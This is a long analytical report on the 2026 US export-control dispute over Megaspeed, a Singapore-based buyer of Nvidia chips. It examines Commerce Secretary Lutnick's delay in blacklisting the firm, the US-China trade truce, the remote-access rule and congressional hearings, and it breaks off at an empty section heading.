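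If the truce failed, China could reimpose many measures it had suspended. These included controls on certain rare earths, industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, also lists extra tariffs, special port fees, export controls on 16 American entities and measures against 11 companies on China's "unreliable entity list". In return, the United States had suspended the affiliates rule and measures against China's maritime industry.

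The truce was also about to expire when Lutnick reportedly gave his warning on 5 November. It was due to end on 10 November, and China did not announce a two-month extension until 9 November, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). BIS had extended the suspension of the affiliates rule less than an hour before the Oval Office meeting, and officials from the two countries were to hold a video call on trade the next day. Lutnick had a good argument for waiting at least a week when somebody in the Situation Room proposed acting "today".

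He could have made a similar argument for much of the year. Trump met Xi in Beijing in May. Xi visited the White House in September, and Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* that the two men were expected to meet again at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The approvals that Axios reported came in May, in August and on 5 November, so each was close to a meeting with Xi. This may explain why action was delayed after Trump approved it, but it doesn't show whether he or Lutnick delayed it. Lutnick reportedly received the May memo before the Beijing trip, but Curi and Caputo do not say whether he went.

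Lutnick's own testimony is the best evidence that he treated export controls as part of the truce. At a Senate hearing in April 2026, he called the affiliates rule "a smart thing" to consider but said it was "part of the balance of that full trade agreement", according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. He also appeared to back away from an earlier promise to bring the rule back in November. His reasoning about the trade agreement, given publicly months before the scandal, is close to what Axios's sources attribute to him over Megaspeed.

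The wider slowdown in blacklisting also suggests a general policy. Reuters has reported that the United States held off blacklisting the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms. Commerce had gone more than a year without adding anyone to the blacklist, so Megaspeed may have been one of many firms awaiting a decision. The truce does less to explain why Commerce added no Turkish or Emirati entities.

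Other parts of the government kept blacklisting Chinese companies during the truce, which weakens this explanation. The Defense Department put Alibaba and others on its list of "military companies" in June 2026. In October, the Department of Homeland Security added three Chinese entities to a list of firms it links to forced labour. China's Commerce Ministry said the October additions went against "the consensus reached by the two heads of state", Trump and Xi, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. blacklisting of Chinese firms* (2026). Trump either did not share Lutnick's level of caution or thought Commerce's Entity List was more dangerous than the others. The second view has some basis, because the Entity List cuts off technology, while the Pentagon's list mainly affects a company's reputation and its access to defence contracts.

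### Keeping China dependent on American chips

On CNBC in July 2025, Lutnick argued for selling chips to China. He said the United States would not offer its best chips, or even its third best, but wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China* (2025) also quoted him saying America should stay "one step ahead of what they can build".

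A technology stack is the chips together with the software that runs on them. A developer who has spent years writing programs for Nvidia's chips would have to redo much of that work to switch to chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. If Chinese companies can buy an adequate Nvidia chip, fewer of them will switch, and Huawei will have fewer customers and less money to improve its own chips. The United States can also still threaten to cut off the supply. The drawback is that China gets more computing power in the meantime.

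The administration changed its mind several times about which chips could be sold to China. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall just within earlier limits, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge on unsold stock. By July it had agreed to allow H20 sales again. In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales in China. He later agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200 in exchange for 25%, and in January 2026 the government formally approved those sales with conditions.

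In April 2026, Lutnick told senators that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to Chinese companies because Beijing would not let them buy the chips. He said China's leaders were "trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry". Reuters's sources also blamed disagreements over the terms in both countries. If the 25% payment depended on sales, it had raised no money by then.

That result counts against the dependence argument, because a government that forbids its companies to buy American chips has understood the risk of dependence and is trying to avoid it. The argument is still partly plausible, since Chinese companies may want the chips even if their government doesn't. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher who spoke to Gordon in 2025, expected Alibaba, Tencent and smaller firms to keep buying Nvidia's products because they needed them to develop AI.

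The argument could explain why Commerce would leave Megaspeed's rental business alone, but not why it would overlook smuggling. An Alibaba engineer who uses Nvidia chips in Malaysia over the internet depends on Nvidia's software just as much as one whose chips are in Shanghai, so somebody who wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology might have seen little harm in the rentals. But more than half of Megaspeed's imports were reportedly Blackwells, which are much more powerful than anything Trump had agreed to sell, and any smuggled into China would have undermined Lutnick's plan to keep the best chips at home. The government also doesn't collect its 25% on smuggled chips.

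Bessent's position is also hard to reconcile with this explanation. In August 2025 he defended the Nvidia deal on much the same grounds as Lutnick, saying "We do not want the standard to become Chinese", and suggested extending the revenue-sharing model to other industries. Yet he later wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List. The two men held similar views on selling chips to China but disagreed about Megaspeed, so those views cannot explain the delay on their own.

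The payments may have mattered less directly. Jennifer Lind, an international relations scholar at Dartmouth College, said of the H20 deal that "political whim and personalist politics" now determined what the government allowed, rather than careful estimates of Chinese military power. Once officials treated export controls as something to trade, it was a small step to treat a blacklisting the same way. The chip sales and the handling of Megaspeed would then both result from the same approach, without one causing the other.

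### Nvidia's influence

Jensen Huang had unusually good access to the people who decided Nvidia's export rules. In July 2025, he reportedly made Nvidia's case to Trump and Lutnick in person, days before the H20 reversal. A year later, Axios reported that Huang had met Lutnick again while Nvidia's business with China was under scrutiny. By then Lutnick had reportedly received the May memo.

A Commerce Secretary would normally meet the head of the world's leading AI chip company, and a meeting doesn't prove that Lutnick did what Huang wanted. But Political Wire's *Howard Lutnick Took Softer Line On Nvidia* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that officials and members of Congress accused Commerce of becoming "too cozy with Nvidia" and failing to police the company's sales to China.

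Critics also point to Lutnick's previous job running Cantor Fitzgerald, a New York investment bank. The bank held about $1.2 billion of Nvidia stock when Trump nominated him, according to CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Banks hold shares for many reasons, including trading on behalf of clients, so the holding doesn't establish that Lutnick himself stood to gain from Nvidia's sales in 2026. His friendship with Huang, which the same report describes as warm, is more relevant to how he might have judged a warning about one of Nvidia's customers.

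Senator Kim's allegation about draft rules is more serious. On 3 December, Kim said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had testified the day before that he had direct access to shape Commerce's export control rules before publication. Kim added that Teter had shared drafts with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, according to Lotz and Pantazi.

Regulators often ask companies about technical details, since a badly drafted chip rule can miss the products it is meant to cover. Showing a draft to the rule's likely targets is much harder to defend, because it would give them time to stockpile chips or move their business to a supplier outside the rule. Alibaba's involvement makes this worse, as its Singapore unit, Apex, was a major customer of Megaspeed. But Kim's account, as reported, doesn't identify the drafts, give dates or connect them to the Megaspeed listing. The Entity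 List procedure does not normally involve a draft for industry comment.

Neither Nvidia nor Commerce appears to have answered Kim's allegation publicly. Nvidia has said in general terms that its policy is to comply with export rules, and the unnamed Commerce official's denial of interference concerned only the BIS investigation. Commerce may have a good explanation for letting Nvidia see drafts, such as a formal consultation with several chipmakers, but it would also need to explain how the drafts reached Alibaba.

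Nvidia had reasons to dislike a listing, even if it had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Nvidia had told reporters that Megaspeed was operating within the rules, so a listing would have been embarrassing. A listing would also have made other cloud companies in Southeast Asia look like riskier customers. Nobody has produced evidence that Nvidia asked Lutnick or Kessler to keep Megaspeed off the list.

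The year without any additions also counts against Nvidia's influence as the main cause, because Nvidia had nothing obvious to gain from protecting a Turkish firm that sent American parts to Iran. Its lobbying could still have made Commerce more reluctant to act against Megaspeed in particular, even if the freeze had started for other reasons.

### The president's own wishes

Lutnick has said repeatedly that Trump makes the decisions about China. When the administration was considering H200 sales in November 2025, he told Bloomberg TV that the president would have the final word and understood Xi "the best", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025). At the April hearing he said that Trump, with a team that included Bessent and Greer, led the trade relationship with China, and that he himself focused on "the rest of the world".

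Trump had approved the H200 sales despite opposition from China hawks, kept the truce going and made personal meetings with Xi a priority. Lutnick could reasonably have concluded that the president would not want to upset Beijing over a company in Singapore. If Lutnick raised this with him in private, as one of Axios's sources said, Trump may well have agreed.

But Lutnick's testimony to senators that China was not his focus also weakens his position. If Bessent and Greer were in charge of trade with China, they were better placed than he was to judge whether a listing would wreck the truce. On 5 November, both were reportedly willing to take that risk and list Megaspeed, but Lutnick objected.

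This explanation also works only if Trump changed his mind in private or his approvals were too vague to count as instructions. Otherwise, Lutnick would have been acting on his own idea of what Trump wanted after Trump had already told him. Loyalty would explain asking Trump once to reconsider, but it would be a poor excuse for ignoring three of his decisions.

Of the four explanations, fear for the truce has the most support. It fits Lutnick's reported words and his April testimony, and it explains at least part of the general slowdown. Trump's softer line probably made it easier for Lutnick to act on that fear. The dependence argument and Nvidia's access could have made him less worried about what Megaspeed was doing, but neither explains why Commerce listed nobody else.

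### The case for waiting

A defender of Lutnick could first argue that a listing would have achieved little by the time officials began pressing for one. Megaspeed had made most of its known purchases by the autumn of 2025. Nvidia had also stopped selling to it by then, according to the government's timeline in *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). A listing could not have retrieved the chips or ended the rentals.

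The possible harm from listing Megaspeed was much larger. If China had responded by restoring its wider rare earth controls, American carmakers and defence companies could have run short of magnets, as they had earlier that year. New mines and processing plants outside China take years to build. Even a small chance of a shortage might have outweighed the benefit of restricting one company that already had most of its hardware. By waiting, Commerce could also still use the listing as leverage, or add Megaspeed when China was less likely to react.

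This is a reasonable argument for choosing the timing carefully, but it would be more convincing if Commerce had used the time to restrict Megaspeed in other ways. BIS could have sent "is informed" letters to Aivres and other server makers, a far less provocative step than a public listing. If Commerce sent them, it got much of the practical benefit of a listing while protecting the truce. If it did not, fear of China's reaction cannot explain why it left those suppliers free to sell.

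### The case for acting

Nvidia's block did not cover everyone who could sell its chips. Megaspeed's main known supplier was Aivres, and Megaspeed reportedly kept buying into 2026. A listing could have required a licence for those later orders, whoever sold the servers. The gain from a listing may therefore not have been small, even if most of the damage had already happened.

Deterrence is another reason. Companies that lend their names to Chinese buyers pay attention to what happens to others who do the same. They could see one of Southeast Asia's largest buyers of Nvidia chips come under investigation and remain free to buy American technology. Smugglers can replace a blacklisted company with a new one, so blacklisting probably does more to deter legitimate suppliers and data centre owners, who have more to lose. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026) quotes Senator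 Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, as saying that the United States cannot keep its lead in AI if the responsible agency "fails to enforce its own controls".

According to one of Caputo and Curi's sources, the other secretaries also answered the warning about a trade war by telling Lutnick that China was already doing what he feared.

China retaliated against US measures in 2026. In June, it responded to the Pentagon's list by putting 10 American entities on its export control list and barring government bodies from buying products made by 46 American companies. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop wrongdoings of adding Chinese firms* (2026) reported that all the targets were connected to the military. China took broader measures in August, after steps by Homeland Security and the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator. These included tighter controls on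 drone parts going to the United States and an investigation of imported printers and copiers, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026).

The secretaries' reply is weaker if it means that China would retaliate whatever the United States did, because Beijing presented both sets of measures as responses to particular American actions and threatened more if Washington continued. The measures show that blacklisting Chinese companies brings retaliation, but they did fairly little harm in 2026 because China chose limited targets and kept its wider rare earth controls suspended. Lutnick was probably right to expect some retaliation and wrong to expect a trade war.

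A week's delay on 5 November was therefore defensible, because the truce was about to expire and China had not yet confirmed its extension, but a delay of most of a year is much harder to justify. China's response to the June listings had given the administration a realistic idea of the risk, and Commerce could have listed Megaspeed at any point in the summer. Lutnick's main remaining defence would be proof that BIS was privately restricting the company's suppliers.

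### How did China respond to the listing?

On 23 November, Commerce eventually did what Lutnick had reportedly warned against and went further, listing six Megaspeed companies together with Apex, the Alibaba unit. Blacklisting part of one of China's best-known companies was more provocative than listing Megaspeed alone, and it came only days after the rule on remote access, which affects many more Chinese firms. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed that rule, saying that America's best chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

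Alibaba immediately objected to the listing of Apex, calling it "erroneous" and promising to use every legal avenue to defend itself, according to Liang (2026) in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. Its spokesperson said Apex had never diverted any advanced chips covered by US controls. Alibaba had also sued over the Pentagon's list and won an early victory, the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily noted in *阿里巴巴回应子公司被列入美实体清单* (2026).

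The Chinese government appears to have taken no public countermeasure against the listing by early December. The table compares this with how it responded to earlier American measures.

| American measure | China's response |
|---|---|
| September 2025: BIS issues the affiliates rule | Much wider rare earth controls in October, later suspended under the truce |
| June 2026: the Pentagon lists Alibaba and others as "military companies" | Export controls on 10 US entities; 46 companies barred from government purchasing |
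| Summer 2026: steps by Homeland Security and the telecoms regulator | Controls on drone parts, an investigation of imported office equipment, measures against six US entities |
| October 2026: Homeland Security adds three entities to its forced labour list | Condemnation and a threat of "necessary measures"; truce extended 11 days later |
| November 2026: rule on remote access, then the listing of Apex and Megaspeed | No government countermeasure reported by early December |

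China's response seems to depend on the size of the American measure. The affiliates rule, which reached thousands of Chinese companies at once, led to a crisis over rare earths. Actions against a few named companies led to protests or limited retaliation. On that basis, the Megaspeed listing was unlikely to start a trade war by itself.

It is too early to say that Lutnick's prediction has failed. China's Commerce Ministry condemned the Pentagon's list on 13 June, according to People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. listing certain Chinese firms as "military companies"* (2026), but Beijing did not announce its countermeasures until 22 June. A similar delay after 23 November would last until early December, and Beijing could take longer if it wanted to respond to the remote access rule at the same time.

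Conditions had also changed since Lutnick's warning. On 5 November, China could have let the truce expire. By 23 November, it had publicly committed to two more months of the truce, so retaliating through rare earths would have meant breaking a promise it had just made. A supporter of Lutnick could therefore attribute the mild reaction to the delay, although this argument would justify waiting only until 9 November.

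China will have an easier opportunity to retaliate on 10 January 2027, when its suspension of the rare earth controls ends. *商务部新闻发言人就调整不可靠实体清单措施答记者问* (吴, 2026) reported that the measures against the 11 American companies are suspended for the same two months, following an eighth round of trade talks. Beijing could let any of these suspensions lapse without announcing a new measure. If it does, Lutnick will have a better case for holding back than he has now, though it would be hard to separate the effect of the Megaspeed listing from that of the remote access rule or a breakdown in the wider trade talks.

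## What changed when Megaspeed was blacklisted on 23 November?

Megaspeed can now legally buy almost no American technology, but it can keep using the chips it bought earlier. The rule on remote access, which took effect four days before the listing, is a bigger threat to its business with Chinese customers. That rule will probably also do more than the listing to limit China's computing power, because it applies to every data centre operator.

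### The seven companies

BIS filed the listing at the Federal Register on Monday 23 November and applied it the same day, according to the Japanese news report *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (日本時事新聞, 2026). *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) had reported it by 5pm in Washington that day, though some accounts date it to 24 November.

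Bot Mutiny gives the names and countries that appear in the notice.

| Company | Listed under | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | The main company |
| Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Megaspeed affiliate |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited | Singapore | Alibaba unit and Megaspeed customer |
| Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary that imported much of its hardware |
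| MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia | Megaspeed affiliate |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Megaspeed affiliate |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Thailand | Megaspeed affiliate |

Speedmatrix is the most important company after Megaspeed itself because, with the affiliates rule suspended, listing only the Singapore company would have left Speedmatrix free to keep buying.

The notice lists PT Megaspeed International but has no entry under Indonesia. This is odd because "PT" is the usual abbreviation for an Indonesian limited company, and Bloomberg had counted Megaspeed imports in Indonesia as well as Malaysia. A careful supplier would still refuse to deal with the company in either country, since the restriction applies to the company and the address mainly helps exporters identify it.

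BIS gives "7Road International" as another name for both the Singapore and Thai companies. 7Road is the Chinese gaming company that owned Megaspeed's business until 2023, so the name may just date from before the split, and it doesn't show that 7Road still controls Megaspeed.

The notice does not mention that Apex belongs to Alibaba. Press reports about Apex's deposits with Megaspeed appeared only in December, so BIS must have used other information to connect the two companies, or seen the same records before journalists did.

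The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based all seven listings on a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion. It used much harsher wording in *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024), where it accused one company of having "diverted or attempted to divert" American goods to Russia, and of misleading behaviour that prevented end-use checks. Megaspeed nevertheless got the same terms as that company, with a licence required for everything subject to US export rules and a presumption of denial. BIS's stated ground for listing Megaspeed doesn't include any complaint about inspections, which fits the company's claim that it cooperated with them.

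Commerce does not appear to have explained the timing. The listing came 18 days after the 5 November meetings and 12 days after Axios's report, on the day Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. Most of the public information about Megaspeed's purchases dates from 2025 or earlier, so new evidence is not an obvious explanation. Officials may, however, have had unreleased evidence.

Embarrassment over the Axios report is a more obvious explanation. But the listing could also have taken about 18 days if Commerce had started work the morning after the Oval Office meeting, since the final paperwork alone seems to take around nine. The dates can't show whether Commerce was carrying out Trump's decision or responding to bad publicity. No public evidence connects the listing with Huang's return.

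### How the remote-access rule works

For years BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. It took this position in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

The new rule only narrows that position. BIS still doesn't require a licence for the rental itself, but whether a company needs one to supply the chips depends on its "knowledge" of who will use them. Under the regulations, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness when somebody deliberately avoids finding out, so a server maker can't protect itself by not asking its buyer who the customers will be.

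The rule applies to data centres "wherever located", so Norwegian and Malaysian operators with Chinese customers are in the same position. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and related software and technology. It does not cover separate shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

BIS defines "significant" computing power as more than 12 million total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,980 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s.

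That is a low limit for AI. Even if all 86,000 chips that Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites had been H100s, Megaspeed would have exceeded the limit by renting fewer than 1% of them to Chinese companies. ByteDance's planned 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia would exceed it more than a hundredfold. A small firm renting a few dozen chips would stay far below it.

An operator can't always avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts "linked data centers" together. These are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. The published descriptions are less clear about how to count several Chinese customers. BIS refers to supplying "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If the limit applied to each customer separately, an operator could let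 ten Chinese companies use 700 H100s each. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the counting method important issues for the industry to comment on.

The duty to get a licence can also pass down the supply chain. Suppose a California server maker sells to a Malaysian operator whose only customers are Malaysian. The remote-access control does not apply to that sale, although the separate requirement for shipments to Malaysia does. If the operator later rents more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the change of use, even if it bought the servers second-hand. Suppliers also cannot use the usual exemption for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts.

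The exception for commercial recommender systems may be hard to police, because the same chips can rank videos and train language models, and ByteDance does both. BIS will have to rely partly on what operators and their customers tell it about how they use the chips.

BIS reviews applications under the remote-access control case by case, so the rule does not ban Chinese customers outright. Some shipments that were already on their way have a 30-day grace period. Another part of the rule, which has little to do with Megaspeed, makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad.

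This is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. Operators that already had Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February to get a licence, which leaves BIS about four weeks after the comment period to change the threshold before those operators have to comply.

### Was this part of what Trump approved?

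No one has reported that Trump approved the remote-access rule on 5 November, but its timing and authorship make that plausible. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule ten days later and credited it to Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council, whose staff Rubio oversees. Bessent and Rubio had both reportedly argued against Lutnick in the Oval Office.

Work on the rule almost certainly began before that meeting. The rule amends ten parts of the export regulations and covers chip manufacturing as well as data centres, and Wiley Rein calls it "long-awaited" in its alert. Officials are unlikely to have written it all in ten days, let alone in the four days after Axios published. But the scandal may have sped up the release. BIS announced the rule on a Sunday, and its docket number appears to carry the next day's date instead of one about nine days earlier.

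If a draft was nearly finished by 5 November, that would help explain the suggestion in the Situation Room that the government could act that day. It would also help explain Lutnick's warning about a trade war, because a rule affecting every large Chinese AI company was much more likely to anger Beijing than blacklisting one Singapore firm.

Axios's description fits less well, because Caputo and Curi wrote about companies suspected of diversion, above all Megaspeed, and renting chips to a Chinese customer over the internet is not diversion. The rule's licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil is closer to what they described, because BIS chose those countries for their diversion risk. Trump may have approved the whole rule, only the idea of restricting exports to the region, or only action against Megaspeed. BIS's announcement doesn't mention a decision by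 the president.

There is a similar possibility for the reported approval in May. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) says that on 31 May BIS issued guidance reminding exporters that they needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, wherever the chips were going. Nobody has reported a connection between the guidance and Trump's approval. If the guidance was Commerce's response to the approval, it was a weak one, because the requirement dated from November 2023.

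### What Megaspeed can still do

The rule's licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand had already made it difficult for Megaspeed to buy new chips. BIS's listing of the company turned this into a near-ban by adding the presumption of denial. The listing also applies if Megaspeed has the chips delivered outside the region.

The listing has a greater effect on everything else a data centre needs. Processors, memory modules, power supplies and network switches fail, and sending Megaspeed a replacement now requires a licence if the part is subject to US export rules. Returning a repaired American server to the company also requires a licence. Megaspeed can buy some foreign-made parts that fall outside those rules, and it can take components from some servers to repair others, so its capacity will probably shrink slowly.

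The listing may not stop Megaspeed from getting some of Nvidia's basic software, because programs that anyone can download for free generally fall outside the export regulations. But paid software, restricted updates and technical help may well need a licence. Many suppliers will also stop providing support they could still lawfully offer, because dropping one customer is safer than having lawyers check every update.

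The listing does not outlaw chips that Megaspeed bought lawfully, but its purchases may not all have been lawful. If Megaspeed was really a Chinese company, its suppliers needed a licence from the start. The regulations also forbid people to use or service goods they know were exported illegally.

In its May guidance, BIS told "bona fide" data centre operators that, until further notice, they did not have to stop using, storing or servicing their chips because of the guidance, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). An operator that had concealed its Chinese headquarters would have trouble claiming this protection. The November rule may raise the risk further, because it makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of past deployments that Chinese companies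 used remotely. Megaspeed's earlier rentals, which most lawyers would probably have considered lawful, could therefore become part of a dispute with the government.

Megaspeed now needs a licence by 17 February for any existing Chinese customer that uses more than the permitted amount of computing power. BIS seems very unlikely to grant one to a company it has just blacklisted, particularly if the customer is Apex. Apex's own listing does not directly prevent it from renting Megaspeed's machines, because a listing restricts the supply of goods, software and technology, and renting out computing power over the internet does not normally count as supplying any of these.

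BIS has specified "future export restrictions" as the consequence if Megaspeed carries on without a licence. These are a serious threat to an operator that needs new chips every year, but Megaspeed has already lost most of its access to American technology. It may decide that losing its Chinese customers would do it more harm than ignoring the deadline. The criminal investigation is a better reason for it to comply, because a knowing breach of the rule would give prosecutors more recent conduct to examine.

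### What the measures don't reach

Neither measure recovers chips already in China. If some of the 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count are there, their owners can keep using them. The same is true of the Blackwells that Bloomberg reported in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. The rules make it illegal to supply these owners with controlled spare parts, but sellers who were willing to smuggle the chips would probably supply the parts too.

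A new company could take over Megaspeed's business under a different name. With the affiliates rule suspended, a new subsidiary would not be on the Entity List, although BIS could still object if it was only buying on behalf of a listed company. The licence requirement in the five countries solves much of this problem, since a new Malaysian buyer needs a licence for advanced chips whatever its name. Elsewhere, BIS may not notice a new buyer until the chips have arrived. India, which was on one of the routes C4ADS traced, is not among the five. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser, so closing such gaps may depend on Lutnick.

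When its suspension ends in January, the affiliates rule would cover Megaspeed's subsidiaries but not Alibaba. The rule applies to companies that a listed firm owns, not to companies that own the listed firm. Apex's parent and sister companies would remain off the Entity List, although other rules already require a licence to send them advanced chips.

A Chinese company could also rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators. That would be a poor way to train a large model, which needs thousands of chips constantly exchanging data, but it would work quite well for running a finished model, because many small groups of chips can process different users' requests. The rule may therefore slow the training of new Chinese models more than it restricts the use of existing ones.

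American data centres may be another gap. The licence requirement covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. A sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Texas is none of these, so the rule does not seem to prevent a Chinese company from renting chips there. But American officials could inspect such a data centre, or order it to stop, much more easily than one in Malaysia.

The November measures also did not end licensed sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which in January set the terms for certain chip exports, is separate from both measures. A Chinese company can still ask a supplier to apply for permission to send it H200s, if Beijing lets it buy them.

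### Early reactions

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November that investigations into Megaspeed were continuing and that his government was still talking to the American authorities. At a news conference in Canberra, he said he did not want Singapore to be "used and abused as a conduit" by companies getting round American export controls, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a CNBC report. His government has a practical reason to cooperate, because the Bureau of Industry and Security warns in the remote-access rule that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. Malaysia, which faces the same threat, had announced its inquiry into Speedmatrix's imports ten days before the listing.

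CNBC's report included no comment from Megaspeed on the listing. The company had earlier dismissed press reports about its business as unsupported by verifiable evidence.

Chinese AI companies would gain little under the rule by rushing to secure more computing power abroad after 19 November. The 90-day period covers only data centres that were supplying them before publication, and new arrangements above the threshold need a licence immediately. Companies that expected the rule could have signed contracts earlier. Senator Kim says Nvidia's lawyer shared draft rules with Alibaba and ByteDance. If that is true and the drafts included this rule, those two companies had more warning than most.

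## What have Congress and the White House done about Lutnick's role?

Trump has repeatedly defended Lutnick and kept him in his job. The Republican-led Senate Banking Committee has pressed Lutnick into agreeing to appear at a public hearing on 17 December, and has authorised a subpoena in case he does not attend. As of 7 December, senators had questioned Nvidia's chief executive about Megaspeed but had not yet questioned Lutnick.

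### Trump's support

On 12 November, a White House official told Curi that Trump had "complete confidence" in Lutnick and called Lutnick "the most transformative Commerce Secretary in modern history". Four days later, Trump confirmed that he had no plans to replace him, according to *Trump Isn't Considering Swapping Out This Cabinet Secretary* (Arcand, 2026). Talking Points Memo's *Trump Is Not Going to Pin Nvidia Blame on Lutnick — For Now* (2026), which is very critical of the president, quoted the words "he's done a very good job".

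On 20 November, Trump told reporters that Lutnick had a natural talent for business and had helped the government buy its stake in the chipmaker Intel, Europa Press reported. Trump added that his own part in the deal had been bigger. On 4 December, the day after the subpoena vote, Lutnick stood beside Trump at a groundbreaking in Arizona for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, according to *Lutnick stands by Trump's side at TSMC groundbreaking event* (Datoc, 2026).

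None of these remarks addresses the report that Lutnick held up action Trump had approved. Trump could have cleared Lutnick of defiance by saying he had agreed to the delay himself, but that would have made him responsible for it. He could also have said he never approved anything specific, but that would have contradicted the account of 5 November that favours four other cabinet members. Praising Lutnick's work on trade and Intel avoided both problems.

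Trump may also not have minded the delay much. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House members that he and Trump had personally negotiated the government's share of Nvidia's sales in China. Trump opened at 50%, Huang suggested 15%, and Huang later accepted 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Nvidia Scandal Puts Trump Allies at Odds Ahead of Lutnick Testimony*). Trump also called Huang twice during Huang's short absence from Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Given this relationship, Trump could have approved action against Megaspeed when his advisers pressed him, then let the matter drop. That would fit both Axios's account and Trump's continued support for Lutnick, but there is no direct evidence for it.

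### How Lutnick came to agree to a public hearing

The Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, wanted Jensen Huang and Lutnick to appear in December and might subpoena them if they did not, Pringle (2026) reported on 13 November in *Senate Banking Committee asks Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify*. Lutnick agreed to testify on 10 December, according to a US official cited in CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him* (2026).

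The committee originally expected Kessler to appear as well. On 19 November, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the chairman, Tim Scott, to add Bessent and question all three together. Scott said he would be happy to arrange Bessent's appearance, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). A joint hearing would make it easier for senators to notice if Lutnick and Bessent gave different accounts of the Situation Room meeting.

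On 1 December, Kennedy told reporters that Lutnick had backed out of testifying. Scott confirmed it and called the refusal "troubling and potentially telling", according to *GOP senator floats Lutnick subpoena after he backs out of testimony* (Bragg, 2026). Scott said he would summon Kessler and was prepared to compel Lutnick to testify. He also demanded that Commerce keep all its documents and communications about Nvidia and Megaspeed. The demand should make deleting messages riskier, but it doesn't require the department to hand them over.

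A White House official said Lutnick was rescheduling his Senate testimony, not refusing to give it. Lotz (2026) reported in *Lutnick reschedules Senate testimony, which now will be behind closed doors* that by midday on 2 December the committee had agreed to a sworn, transcribed, closed-door interview on 17 December.

That arrangement lasted a few hours. According to Kight (2026), in *How Lutnick went from "no" to "LFG" on Jensen Huang testimony*, Scott spoke to Lutnick several times that Wednesday and repeated the threat of a subpoena. Scott then called Katie Bailey, the White House's new director of legislative affairs. Within 30 minutes, and before telling Scott, Lutnick posted that he had "nothing to hide" and would appear in public on the 17th.

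Kight's source was close to Scott, who had an interest in looking tough. Still, the half-hour gap suggests that someone in the White House told Lutnick to accept a public hearing, or at least told him that the White House would not support him if he refused. So Trump's backing has done more to keep Lutnick in his job than to protect him from Congress.

The full committee will attend the hearing, although on 2 December the two sides were still discussing how the questioning would work. Kight did not mention Kessler or Bessent as witnesses.

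### What the subpoena vote allows

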